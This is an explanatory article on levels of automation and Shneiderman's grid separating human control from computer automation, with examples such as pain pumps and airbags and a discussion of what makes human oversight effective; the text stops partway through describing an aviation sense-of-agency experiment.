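# Human control and computer automation as two separate dimensions of autonomy

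## The single scale of automation levels

Automation is the use of machines to do the sensing, deciding and acting that people would otherwise do. Engineers usually describe how automated a system is by placing it on a single ordered scale, which runs from a person doing all the work to a machine doing all of it. The steps on this scale are called levels of automation, and researchers, armed forces and standards bodies have applied them to undersea robots, aircraft, uncrewed boats and cars. Many people also read the scale as a measure of autonomy, meaning the extent to which a machine runs without human involvement.

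Critics say that a single scale mixes up how much the machine does with how far people can set, understand, change and stop what it does. If the two are separate, a system could be high on both. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman gave the best-known version of this view in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), where he replied to the single scale with a grid that has human control on one axis and computer automation on the other.

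With adaptive cruise control, the driver chooses a speed and a following distance, and the car measures the gap to the vehicle ahead and works the throttle and brakes to keep to both settings. The driver still steers, watches the road, and can cancel the system by touching the brake pedal. The driver's job has changed from pressing the pedals to what engineers call supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, watches an automated process and steps in when needed.

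### Ten levels for undersea work

The scale that most people cite comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on how a person could work a distant vehicle's sensors and mechanical arms with a computer's help. Divers were then close to the limit of the depths they could reach safely, and nobody could build a robot to do such jobs unaided, so the practical question was how to split the work between person and computer. Sheridan and Verplank listed ten possible splits in a three-page table. The version in circulation is shorter, and Shneiderman takes it from a paper that Sheridan wrote with two colleagues in 2000.

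| Level | What the computer does | What the person still has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Every decision and every action |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | A choice among all of them |
| 3 | Cuts the options to a few | A choice among those few |
| 4 | Recommends one option | The choice to follow it or not |
| 5 | Acts on its recommendation once the person agrees | Approval |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects within a set time | A veto, against the clock |
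| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Knowledge after the fact |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Knowledge for the asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it chooses to | Whatever the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

Up to level 4, the person chooses, and the levels differ only in how many options the computer offers. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects. From level 7 upward, the computer acts first, and the levels differ only in what it tells the person afterward.

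As the levels rise, the scale shifts from describing the person's choices to describing the computer's need for permission, and then to describing what the person is told. Automation doesn't increase from level 7 to level 10, because the computer already decides and acts by itself at level 7. Each further step only reduces what the person knows. A designer could move a system from level 9 to level 7 by making it always report its actions, without taking any tasks away from the computer.

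### Stages, and the levels for cars

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added a second distinction in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). They asked which functions of a system designers should automate, and to what extent, and divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. In cruise control, a sensor measures the gap to the car ahead, and a computer calculates how fast the gap is closing, selects an amount of braking, and applies the brakes. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. The ten-level table covers only part of this sequence. Its heading in the 2000 paper, which MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* reproduces, is "Levels of Automation of Decision and Action Selection".

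The stages matter because workplaces do not automate in the order one might expect. Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues (2022), in *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, used a large survey of German workers to study technologies that give instructions to their users. A substantial part of the automation they found was at the decision stage, while people still carried out the actions. None of the ten levels describes a machine that gives orders to a person who then does the physical work, but describing each stage separately shows this arrangement clearly.

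For cars, the usual scale is the one from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels. A chart that SAE International (2021) issued for general readers describes what the features at each level do:

| Level | Name | What the features do |
|---|---|---|
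| 0 | No Driving Automation | Warn, or help for a moment |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Support either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Support both steering and speed |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Drive, under limited conditions |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Drive, under limited conditions |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Drive, under all conditions |

Levels 3 and 4 look alike in this table, but they differ in what happens when the feature fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. At Level 3, a person in the car has to be ready to take over, while a Level 4 feature has to bring the car to a safe state by itself.

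Popular accounts of SAE International's levels tend to omit some of their conditions. A level applies to the feature in use at the moment, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one stretch of road and Level 0 on the next. It describes the role the design assigns to the driver, whatever the driver actually does. Someone who stops watching the road with cruise control on is still the driver, and is neglecting that role. The taxonomy also excludes systems that intervene only briefly, such as automatic emergency braking.

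Because of that last exclusion, a car whose only such equipment is an emergency brake is at Level 0. But the brake senses a hazard, decides and acts before the driver has agreed, which would put it at 7 or higher on Sheridan and Verplank's list. Both scales run from manual to automatic, but they place the same device toward opposite ends because SAE's levels measure how much of the driving a machine does over time, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's list describes who has authority over a particular action.

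### The trade-off inside the scale

On both scales, a designer picks one point on a line between human control and computer automation. Shneiderman objects that this makes any gain in automation seem to require a loss of human control. He names the SAE levels as an example of the mistake and admits that his own earlier writing repeated it.

The criticism of the single scale is partly fair. In one sense the trade-off is true by definition, since the driver does not do whatever part of the driving the car does. SAE needs no more than this, and the 2021 text lists both "autonomous" and "control" as deprecated terms, apparently to avoid claiming more. But readers go wrong when they assume that a driver who does less also has less say. Someone who switches on adaptive cruise control hands over most of the pedal work but keeps most of the say, because they still set the speed and the gap and can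 switch the system off instantly.

Still, the assumed trade-off is common, though not inevitable. Niehaus and colleagues note that a high level of automation usually goes with less freedom for workers in how they do a task, although fully autonomous and reliable systems can allow more varied work.

Automation levels are still useful. Lawmakers need to specify which vehicles a rule covers, and engineers need a shorthand for what they expect of the driver. SAE International gives both as reasons for having a standard. It describes its taxonomy as "descriptive and informative rather than normative", so the taxonomy does not rank a Level 4 car as better than a Level 2 car.

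Levels gave people a common vocabulary for discussing a design in a recent naval project. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, named each level of an eight-level NASA scale and built control screens for a fleet of uncrewed boats at two of them. At Level 4 the computer proposes tasks and the operator selects one, but if the operator doesn't choose in time, the computer goes ahead with its own proposal. At Level 6 the operator sets goals, and the computer chooses and starts the tasks. Two naval experts worked through a scenario of rising urgency and preferred neither level throughout. The team then designed a mixture, in which the computer gathers and interprets sightings largely by itself but waits for approval before any action that is critical to safety or could escalate a confrontation. Two further experts assessed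 it, and again the level they wanted depended on the step and the situation. Four experts are very few, and they were judging a design concept rather than a working fleet, but the result fits the four stages well because the final design had no single level.

### Objections before the grid

Doubts about the scale are much older than Shneiderman's grid. Shneiderman quotes one of the first, from the scale's co-author Sheridan, who remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

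In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, an advisory body to the US Department of Defense, advised the department to drop the debate over levels of automation. The task force had heard from several organisations on how definitions of levels might guide new designs. Its members, who included retired senior officers, technologists and academics, agreed unanimously that the definitions had no bearing on the real problems, successes or missed opportunities they had looked at. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) reprints the reasoning. Readers of Sheridan's list, the board wrote, often assume that a vehicle operates at one level and that a development programme can work through the levels in order of increasing difficulty. But a real mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and each can have its own division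 of labour. An uncrewed aircraft may hold its altitude without help while an operator aims the camera by hand, so no single level describes both. The board called levels "unproductive" as a scientific basis for a development roadmap, but this criticism does not rule out using them to describe a single function.

Bradshaw and colleagues gave seven objections of their own to levels of automation. The most damaging is that levels are not consistently ordinal, meaning it is not always clear which of two arrangements is higher. Their example is a machine that is low in self-sufficiency (it cannot do the task well alone) and high in self-directedness (nobody is restraining it). Sheridan and Verplank's list has the same problem. Suppose one machine gives its operator two seconds to object and then does something irreversible, while a second acts immediately, reports what it did, and lets the operator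 undo it at leisure. The first is at level 6 and the second at level 7, but most people would feel more in charge of the second, so a higher level does not always mean less human control.

Another of their reasons is that functions differ in kind. Handing one to a machine changes the work left for the person, as when a driver stops pressing the pedals and starts supervising the car. A single scale encourages designers to treat reasoning, deciding, acting and teamwork as interchangeable units that can be handed over without changing anything else.

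They also argue that autonomy is relative to context. A thermostat works well on its own in a house, but the same device, with the same level of automation, would be useless outdoors in an Antarctic winter, because it wasn't designed for those conditions. A machine's level of automation is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust it unless the task and surroundings are also specified.

### Endsley's defence

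In 2018, the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted an issue to the argument. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the lead article by the engineer David Kaber acknowledged several standing criticisms, including that levels do not settle who is responsible for an outcome, and other specialists replied. In one reply, *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design*, Mica Endsley of the firm SA Technologies accepted that designers need a broader model than a list of levels, but kept the level as one of the choices in that model.

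Endsley's case rests on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening now and what will happen next. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which the people overseeing a system become less aware of the situation, and less able to take over when they must, as the system becomes more autonomous and reliable. If that is right, the amount of automation affects the human overseer, and a designer has to choose that amount, whatever it is called. Levels of automation also began as an improvement on the traditional approach, in which designers gave each task either to the person or to the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, explored the settings in between, which researchers were proposing as a way to keep operators involved and aware.

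Endsley's version of the idea is also more modest than the one the Defense Science Board attacked. In her slides, *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, the designer picks a level for each function separately and the level can change over time, so the complaint about giving a whole vehicle one number doesn't apply.

Kaber's colleagues remained divided. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, thought that a revised model could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that levels predict human performance well enough to be useful to designers, and described a "crisis of confidence" that Kaber's proposals would not resolve. Forty years after his list, Sheridan suggested in a passage quoted by EE World that a science of dividing work between people and machines might be "an unachievable objective". SAE's version is also still disputed.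 *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews its evolution and the criticisms of it.

Endsley is right that how much to automate is a real decision that affects people. But her scheme does not answer the objection about order, because it still places each function on a line from manual work, through decision aids and supervisory control, to full autonomy. A designer who wants to give the machine more to do and the person more control over it cannot do both by moving along that line.

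## The grid of human control and computer automation

Shneiderman replaced the line with two axes at right angles. The horizontal axis is computer automation, or how much the machine does, and the vertical axis is human control, or how much say people have over it. Both run from low to high, with no finer scale. He explains the grid mostly by placing familiar devices on it.

The idea grew out of Shneiderman's textbook, *Designing the User Interface*. In slides for a 2021 talk, Shneiderman (2021) quoted the phrase "Balancing automation & human control" from the first edition of 1986. That wording still fits the single scale. Another set of his slides, on the National Academies website, quotes "Ensuring human control while increasing automation" from the 2016 edition. By then he evidently thought that automation could increase without reducing human control. The grid followed in the 2020 paper,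 and Shneiderman's book *Human-Centered AI* (2022) devotes one of its five parts to it.

Shneiderman wants the grid to lead designers to systems that are "reliable, safe and trustworthy". In his usage, reliability comes from engineering practices such as testing and keeping records of what a system did. Safety comes from managers who invite reports of problems and review near misses, and trustworthiness comes from outside bodies such as regulators, auditors and insurers. All three depend heavily on the organisations around a device, and none is a position on the grid. But Shneiderman also uses the phrase to label the grid's upper right, so readers may easily assume that a device anywhere else cannot be reliable, safe and trustworthy.

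### The four quadrants

A phone camera is a clear example of a system high on both axes. The camera sets the aperture and focus, compensates for shaking hands and adjusts for difficult light. The user frames the shot while watching a live image of the result, chooses when to take it, and can change the flash, filters and many other settings. Sometimes the autofocus picks a bush instead of the person behind it, and a user who knows how can correct it by touching the person on the screen. The camera automates much of the work of photography, but little that most photographers wanted to keep doing themselves.

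The elevator, which Shneiderman also counts as high on both, is a less obvious fit. Passengers choose a direction and then a floor, lights and tones confirm each choice, and a display shows how far the car has come. The rest is automated, including the choice of which car to send, although firefighters and moving crews have override controls. Passengers have very little control if it is measured by the number of choices they can make. Shneiderman calls their control "appropriate", and he seems to rate it highly because they get the choices they care about and can predict what each button will do. Elsewhere in the same paper, he uses elevator shafts as an example of a setting so standardised that a computer can take over more of the task, which would move the elevator toward the quadrant for low human control and high automation.

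The lower-right quadrant combines high automation with low human control. Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and defensive weapons belong here because they must act before any person could. Killoran and Park's (2024) book review, *Human-Centered AI, by Ben Shneiderman*, notes that people sometimes want to give up control, as with the airbag, which deploys far faster than anyone can react. Since nobody can step in during the event, Shneiderman asks for extremely careful design and extensive testing beforehand, and for monitoring once the device is in wide use.

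He also places some predictable tasks that are not urgent at the lower right, such as automatic transmission. Drivers had plenty of time to change gear by hand, and did so for decades, but the task is well understood and they seldom have reason to override the machine. Shneiderman (2022), in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, recalls that early automatic transmissions performed poorly, and that engineers refined them over several decades until they generally did better than people. Drivers can still take over on steep hills or icy roads.

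Riding a bicycle, playing the piano, baking and playing with children are at the upper left of the grid, where human control is high and automation is low. Shneiderman calls this the region of human mastery. People may use a computer for training or review, but they want to do the activity themselves, so automation is low by choice and not because engineers have yet to develop it.

The lower left holds devices with little human control and little automation, such as clocks, mousetraps and land mines. Shneiderman says little about this quadrant. The land mine shows that a simple device can be deadly, but it is an odd example of low automation. A mine detects a footstep and explodes without human input, much as an airbag detects a crash and inflates. If automation is the share of the task that the machine carries out, the mine belongs on the high-automation side with the airbag. Shneiderman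 may have been rating how simple the mechanism is.

### The two danger regions

Shneiderman shades two more areas of the grid grey to mark danger. Excessive automation lies at the far end of the automation axis, where people cannot correct the machine's mistakes. His main example is the anti-stall software of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, which played a part in two fatal crashes. Excessive human control lies at the far end of the control axis, where nothing stops a person from making a disastrous mistake. Designers usually guard against this with an interlock, which blocks an action unless certain conditions are met. For example, a self-cleaning oven has an interlock that keeps the door shut while the inside is above 600°F. Shneiderman holds that when a person can make a deadly mistake, the design is at fault.

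An airbag and the 737 MAX software both act without human approval, so the amount of automation can't be the only difference between them. Shneiderman criticizes the aircraft's designers for believing their system could not fail, leaving it out of the manual, and not training pilots to override it. A driver, however, could do nothing useful with an airbag override. Whether automation is excessive therefore depends on whether a person could have helped but lacked the knowledge or the means. A designer can't determine this from the horizontal axis, which shows only the amount of automation.

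It is just as hard to say where the other region begins. In his 2022 essay, Shneiderman asks, without giving an answer, whether cars should prevent drivers from going more than 20 miles per hour above the speed limit. He thinks this would save many lives, but it would also slow down a parent rushing an injured child to hospital.

### One pain pump in four designs

To show how a single product can fall in any of the four quadrants, Shneiderman uses the example of a device that gives pain medicine to patients who are recovering from surgery, have severe cancer, or are in a hospice.

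| Design | Human control | Computer automation | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drip bag | Low | Low | A fixed amount of morphine flows at regular intervals |
| Sensor-driven pump | Low | High | The machine selects each dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and body-sign sensors |
| Trigger with limits | High | Low | The patient squeezes a trigger for medicine, within fixed limits |
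| Trigger with sensors and monitoring | High | High | The patient squeezes a trigger, the machine works out a suitable dose, and hospital staff oversee the pumps |

Replacing the drip bag with the sensor-driven pump raises automation, because the machine now takes readings and sets doses, but it gives the patient no more control than before. Shneiderman points out a weakness in this design, which is that the sensors do not measure how much pain the patient feels. The patient has this information, which matters most, but has no way to use it.

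The trigger solves that problem, but a patient who controls the medicine could take an overdose. An interlock guards against this by disabling the trigger after each dose, typically for 6 to 10 minutes, and by capping the total dose over a period of 1 to 4 hours. Without the cap, a patient who pressed at every opportunity could still get about ten doses an hour with a 6-minute lockout, or about six with a 10-minute lockout.

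Hospitals use pumps of this kind. According to a patient leaflet from UW Health, an American hospital system, the lockout is likewise "often 6-10 minutes", to give the medicine time to work. Without this pause, someone still in pain might press again before the first dose had taken effect. Two nurses set the pump to give the amount the doctor has ordered, according to the same leaflet. The patient there chooses when to take a dose, but the doctor sets its size, so several people share the human control in this design.

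The lockout is also a small piece of automation, a timer that can block a request. Shneiderman still places the design at the upper left, so a design can rate high on human control even if it limits what the patient can do and when. A pump with no limits would be a case of excessive human control.

In the fourth design, the patient still operates the trigger, but the pump uses sensors and machine learning to choose a dose suited to the patient and the disease, and prevents overdosing. Patients can get an explanation of how the pump works and why limits matter. A hospital control centre monitors hundreds of pumps, deals with power cuts and other failures, reviews records and collects data for the next model.

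The fourth design is clearly more automated than the plain trigger, but the change in control is less clear. Shneiderman describes the plain trigger as letting the patient control both the size and the frequency of doses, whereas in the fourth design the machine chooses the size. In exchange, the patient gets explanations, and hospital staff can monitor every pump and respond when one fails. Shneiderman counts this combination as high control. That is reasonable if control means that people in general are in charge of the pumps, but a patient who wants a larger dose than the machine will give might not see the change as a gain. He gives no figures for pain relief or overdoses under the four designs, so the example illustrates the grid but doesn't show that the fourth pump would be the best.

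### "Often, but not always"

Shneiderman writes that the upper right quadrant is "often, but not always" the goal. He thinks designers need it for complex and poorly understood tasks, in settings that vary and require creative decisions. Designers cannot build in the right response to conditions they cannot foresee, so someone has to be able to redirect the machine. High automation with little human control may be enough for well-understood tasks, and people rightly want full mastery of some activities.

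The value of human control also depends on how much time people have to decide. Shneiderman notes that when an algorithm gives medical advice or helps manage investments, a decision maker may be able to reflect on its recommendation, consult colleagues or investigate further. High control is worth having in these cases because people have time to use it, which they don't with a defibrillator.

A task can also change quadrant. As its setting becomes more standardised and a design proves itself, Shneiderman expects the machine to do more and people to supervise less, and he says that such systems can still be reliable, safe and trustworthy. Tasks within a single product can also need different balances of control and automation. In his 2022 essay on driving, parking "can be highly automated", while meeting an emergency vehicle calls for full human control, because the driver may have to follow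 hand signals from the police. The philosopher Gloria Andrada, discussing Shneiderman's book in *On Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, likewise writes that the correct balance depends on the task, and that a high degree of control under high automation is possible and "in many cases, desirable".

The camera example is enough to show that a system can be high on both human control and computer automation, which refutes the idea that more automation must always mean less control. Shneiderman also claims that designs of this kind raise human performance and are more likely to be reliable, safe and trustworthy. He supports this comparative claim with a series of successful products, but gives no measurements comparing them with alternatives. He calls for objective measures of both control and autonomy as future research. In a second paper from 2020, he expected that some people would challenge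 his ideas and that others would refine them or validate them with quantitative and qualitative studies.

Shneiderman concedes in the first paper that people lose skills they may need when the automation fails, and that they find it hard to stay vigilant when they rarely have to act. Both problems particularly affect the upper right quadrant, where a person can have full control but be too out of practice to use it. Andrada makes a similar point about satellite navigation, which Shneiderman uses as an example of shared control, in which the software offers routes and the traveller picks one. Andrada cites growing evidence that the devices do not always improve people's own ability to navigate, and warns against assuming that people who can do more with a tool have themselves become more able.

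Shneiderman ends each part of the book with a "skeptic's corner" chapter that presents counterarguments to his main points, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022). In *Summary and Skeptic's Corner* (2022), which closes the first part, he grants that automation disrupts people's working lives. He also sees value in the rationalist tradition of AI research, which relies on logic and the laboratory, and says he now combines it with observing people in real settings. These concessions are about AI in general and do not change the grid.

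### The lower right quadrant is not a fault

Later accounts of the grid often omit the "not always". *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on how people and AI work together, gives the upper right quadrant as the design goal and mentions no exceptions. HFES's reviewer describes the aim as the maximum automation that still permits the highest level of human supervisory control. By either account, an airbag falls short of the ideal, even though giving the driver more control would not improve it.

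*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) goes further. It defines excessive autonomy as high automation with low human control, which covers the whole lower right quadrant, and claims that the framework "explicitly flagged" this combination as problematic. But Shneiderman attaches the warning only to excessive automation, which he lists separately from full computer control. He also puts pacemakers and anti-lock brakes in that quadrant as devices that need to be there.

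Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, makes the same equation and extends it to the opposite corner of the grid, defining "over-control" as high human control with low automation. That definition would class playing the piano as a type of system failure. The two texts are not independent, since Wei Xu wrote one and co-wrote the other. Xu's 2026 chapter is the more careful of the two, and its error is confined to the labels. It says that designers should "often" pursue high levels of both control and automation, and that the choice depends on context, including whether a task needs quick automated action.

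Shneiderman made it easy to miss the exceptions to high control and high automation. The introduction to his paper calls this combination "the new goal" without qualification, and the short summary on his website does not mention the exceptions. Xu's chapter and the chapter with Liu both reprint the plainest of his diagrams, which does not mark the regions for mastery, rapid action and danger. But the exceptions were part of the framework from the beginning. In the abstract of his first draft, dated February 10, 2020, Shneiderman already promised to explain when full human control or full computer control is necessary.

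Liu and Xu describe two real dangers, trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before any trader can react and a diagnostic system whose reasoning no clinician can check or override. Shneiderman also cites the first problem. He notes that high-frequency trading has caused crashes that cost billions of dollars within minutes, though he adds that market managers with adequate logs can often repair the damage afterwards. A clinician has the time and expertise to catch a diagnostic mistake, so the system should let them inspect and overrule its recommendation. That remedy would not suit everything in the lower right quadrant, because an airbag, for example, has to deploy faster than a person could approve it.

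## What counts as human control and what counts as automation

Shneiderman's axes have no units, so readers have to work out what "high" and "low" mean from his examples. The examples are enough for placing a camera or a piano, but when two people disagree about a placement, they can't tell whether they disagree about the device or about what the axis means.

### What to count as automation

Some standard definitions of automation would make the grid pointless. MITRE reports that a 1991 definition by the aviation researcher C. E. Billings is widely accepted, under which automation "controls a function or task without human intervention". Under this definition, any human power to intervene makes a system less automated, so no system could be high on both axes. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), which rates AI agents by inspecting their code, uses a similar term, "decision autonomy", for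 a system's ability to implement decisions without human oversight. That term suits a risk assessment, which looks for missing oversight, but it can't serve as the horizontal axis.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes an international standard that reserves the word "autonomy" for systems able to change their own goal or intended use without outside intervention. Under that definition, airbags and elevators would have no autonomy, though both do a great deal by themselves.

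The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device independently doing a function that a person formerly did. This definition excludes airbags, because no person ever did what an airbag does.

A simpler approach is for a designer to list the sensing, deciding and acting that the task requires and ask what share of it the machine carries out, regardless of who used to do it and who can interfere. The machine's share can differ from one part of the work to another. For example, a 1987 scheme by the aviation researcher E. L. Wiener, which MITRE describes, rated computer monitoring and computer controlling separately. An aircraft that warns of high ground while the pilot flies by hand would rate high on monitoring and low on controlling.

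People often mix two other things into the rating. One is sophistication, or how complex the machine's processing is. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers evaluate AI agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026) distinguish reactive designs, which follow fixed if-then rules, from deliberative ones, which hold an internal picture of their surroundings and reason about it. A purely reactive machine can handle only situations its designers anticipated. The other is initiative, or whether the machine starts without a command.

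Human control, the share of a task that a machine does, and the machine's sophistication can vary independently. A dishwasher does nearly all of the washing with a few sensors and timers, but it starts only when someone presses the button. A system that reads medical scans can be far more sophisticated and still do a smaller share of its task, because a doctor makes the diagnosis and treats the patient.

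### The mousetrap and the airbag

The mousetrap raises the same difficulty as the land mine because Shneiderman rates it low on automation, although it reacts to an event by itself, as an airbag does. The mouse releases the trap's spring by nudging a small plate. An airbag inflates when sensors register a sudden deceleration and a control unit determines that it is severe enough to be a crash, which sets off an igniter.

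| | Mousetrap | Airbag |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task during the event | All of it | All of it |
| Sophistication | One mechanical threshold | Sensors and software that tell a crash from a pothole |
| Type of design | Reactive | Reactive |
| Starts without a command | Yes, once someone has set it | Yes |

Only sophistication clearly separates them. Shneiderman calls power steering and automatic transmission "mature automations", and cars had both long before they had computers. This counts against taking the axis label literally and saying that a mousetrap has zero computer automation because it has no computer.

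The best defence of his placement is that the task may include more than the trap snapping shut. If the task is keeping a kitchen free of mice, a person has to choose the spot, bait the trap, empty it and set it again, so the trap does a modest share of the work. A driver does nothing to operate an airbag between the factory and the crash. A rating of the machine's share therefore means little until someone has defined the task, including where it begins and ends.

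For the narrower task of catching a mouse that has arrived, a mousetrap allows as little human control as an airbag. Nobody can intervene once either device is set, and the trap closes on a finger as readily as on a mouse. Sophistication is still worth recording separately because it affects how much testing a device needs. Crash software has to be tested in many different collisions, whereas anyone can see how a spring works.

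Initiative doesn't belong on the automation axis either, because it is partly a matter of control. A thermostat switches the heating on without being asked, but it does so to reach a temperature the resident chose.

### Five kinds of control

Engineers define control narrowly. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification from two international standards bodies, defines it as comparing a system's output with the expected output and correcting any mismatch. A system is controllable if it can show its state to a controller and can accept and carry out the controller's instructions. The controller can be a human or another machine. Controllability is a property of the system itself, so a system can be controllable even when no one is controlling it.

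*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) holds that someone is in control if they can keep setting and resetting attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It warns against treating mechanisms for sensing, deciding and intervening as sufficient for control, because a system can reliably achieve goals that somebody has already set. Suppose a landlord locks a tenant's thermostat at 19°C. The heating reliably maintains that temperature, but the tenant has no control over it.

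Human control therefore has several parts:

| Kind of control | Example |
|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Choosing a room temperature or a cruising speed |
| Steering the process | Touching the screen to move a camera's focus |
| Understanding the state | Seeing the present temperature and hearing the heating start |
| Vetoing or stopping | Halting a dishwasher in the middle of its cycle |
| Undoing | Removing a filter from a photograph |

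Understanding changes nothing by itself, but the other four depend on it. Undoing is the one most often missing, because many actions, such as giving a patient a dose of morphine, are irreversible.

A stop button may also give people less control than it seems to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. The button would still work, but pressing it would do so much harm that the threat of using it carries little weight.

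Of the five, Liu and Xu stress the power to define goals and the final authority to reject or alter a system's output. They add that the choice must take effect. If a doctor disputes a diagnosis, the system has to let the doctor change it and then use the changed version.

These kinds of control can't be combined into a single score. A train passenger with an emergency brake can stop the train but can't choose where it goes, and there is no common scale for comparing the two. A rating of "high" is informative only if the rater specifies which kind of control it refers to.

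### Whose control, and when

The airbag's low rating for human control describes only the driver's control during a crash. Other people have plenty of control at other times. Engineers choose how severe a crash must be to set off the bag, regulators decide which tests a car must pass, and investigators can prompt a recall. If all of this counted, nearly every manufactured device would rate high on human control, and the axis would no longer distinguish most devices from one another.

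Shneiderman's ratings of human control don't always refer to the same person's control. He expects the ideal car of 2040 to be high on both human control and automation. But he also expects drivers to have less to do, while regional centres, similar to air traffic control, manage the flow of thousands of cars and change road speeds. Much of the human control over the car would then belong to people in those centres. A driver who wants to go faster than the centre allows might reasonably rate the same design low on human control.

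Xu defines controllability broadly, as people's capacity to direct, oversee, intervene in and override an AI system, from its design through to regulation. This definition is useful for finding where control might lie, but it is too broad for rating a product. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly treats control as a property of the whole arrangement of people and technology. That is right about safety, since limits on what a system may do, automatic monitoring and rehearsed responses can restrain it without a person approving each action. But a designer also has to specify who can do what, and when. The interests of these people can conflict. For example, nurses who set the limits on a pain pump take some control over the dose from the patient.

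### Being in the loop

When asked about control, many organisations say that there is a "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase conflates two different loops. In an information loop, people are told what is happening but are not normally expected to act on it, as when a colleague keeps someone "in the loop" about a project. In a control loop, information comes in from sensors and instructions go back out to the parts that act. A security guard watching a camera feed of a driverless train is in an information loop, while a dispatcher who can also slow the train is in a control loop.

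Wilson and colleagues think loops of any kind poorly describe AI systems that make decisions about people, because the outcome doesn't routinely return to the sources of the information. This seems too strict a test of control. A bank employee who can overturn a loan refusal has real control over the decision, even if nothing returns to the sources of the data. Their distinction still helps show that a person can be present and informed but unable to change anything.

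According to Wilson and colleagues, the European Union's data protection law gives people certain rights to an explanation only when a decision is based solely on automated processing. An organisation may therefore escape the duty to explain by adding a person to the process, even if that person's role is only nominal.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, examines what an overseer needs beyond being present. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and propose that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

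- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, which interventions are available and what they would lead to.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to do the job properly.

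The requirement of causal power excludes mere observers and people who have only pseudo-options, such as pressing a broken stop button or objecting in a workplace that ignores objections by default. An unattractive option is still a real one, so a worker who could halt a production line has causal power even if halting it would be foolish. How much power is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while with software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that a person can disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier.

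A person overseeing a system can lose self-control simply by getting bored. If watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight fails, however good the controls are. Time pressure can undermine several conditions for oversight at once, because a person may need more than a few seconds to understand a warning and more than a fraction of a second to press the button.

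All four conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave the thresholds vague on purpose, so the conditions serve as a checklist, not a measure. They also fit the vertical axis imperfectly, because effective oversight differs from control. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, a racist overseer deliberately overrides a university's software whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person is a bad overseer but has a great deal of control. The first three conditions help show how much control someone has, and the fourth concerns how they will use it.

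Designers have some influence even over intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to interfaces and jobs. It suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, though designers may not be able to stop people with bad motives. The EU's AI Act says little about intentions, but Sterz and colleagues find the other three conditions reflected in its article on human oversight, which requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to understand, override and stop them.

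### Feeling in control

One seemingly easy way to measure the vertical axis is to ask users whether they feel in control. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested how automation affects the sense of agency, the feeling that one is causing what happens. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them experts in aircraft control, supervised a simulated plane on a fixed path. When another aircraft got in the way, the plane had to change its heading. The computer always detected the conflict, and the researchers varied how the person and the computer divided the remaining steps.

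| Condition | Chooses the heading | Dials it in | Presses the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision | Computer | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision and dialling | Computer | Computer | Participant |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Each participant completed nine trials in every condition. After each set of nine, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. The result of each manoeuvre appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the command took effect, and participants estimated this delay as an indirect measure of their sense of agency. People perceive the time between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than the same interval after an involuntary movement, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency.

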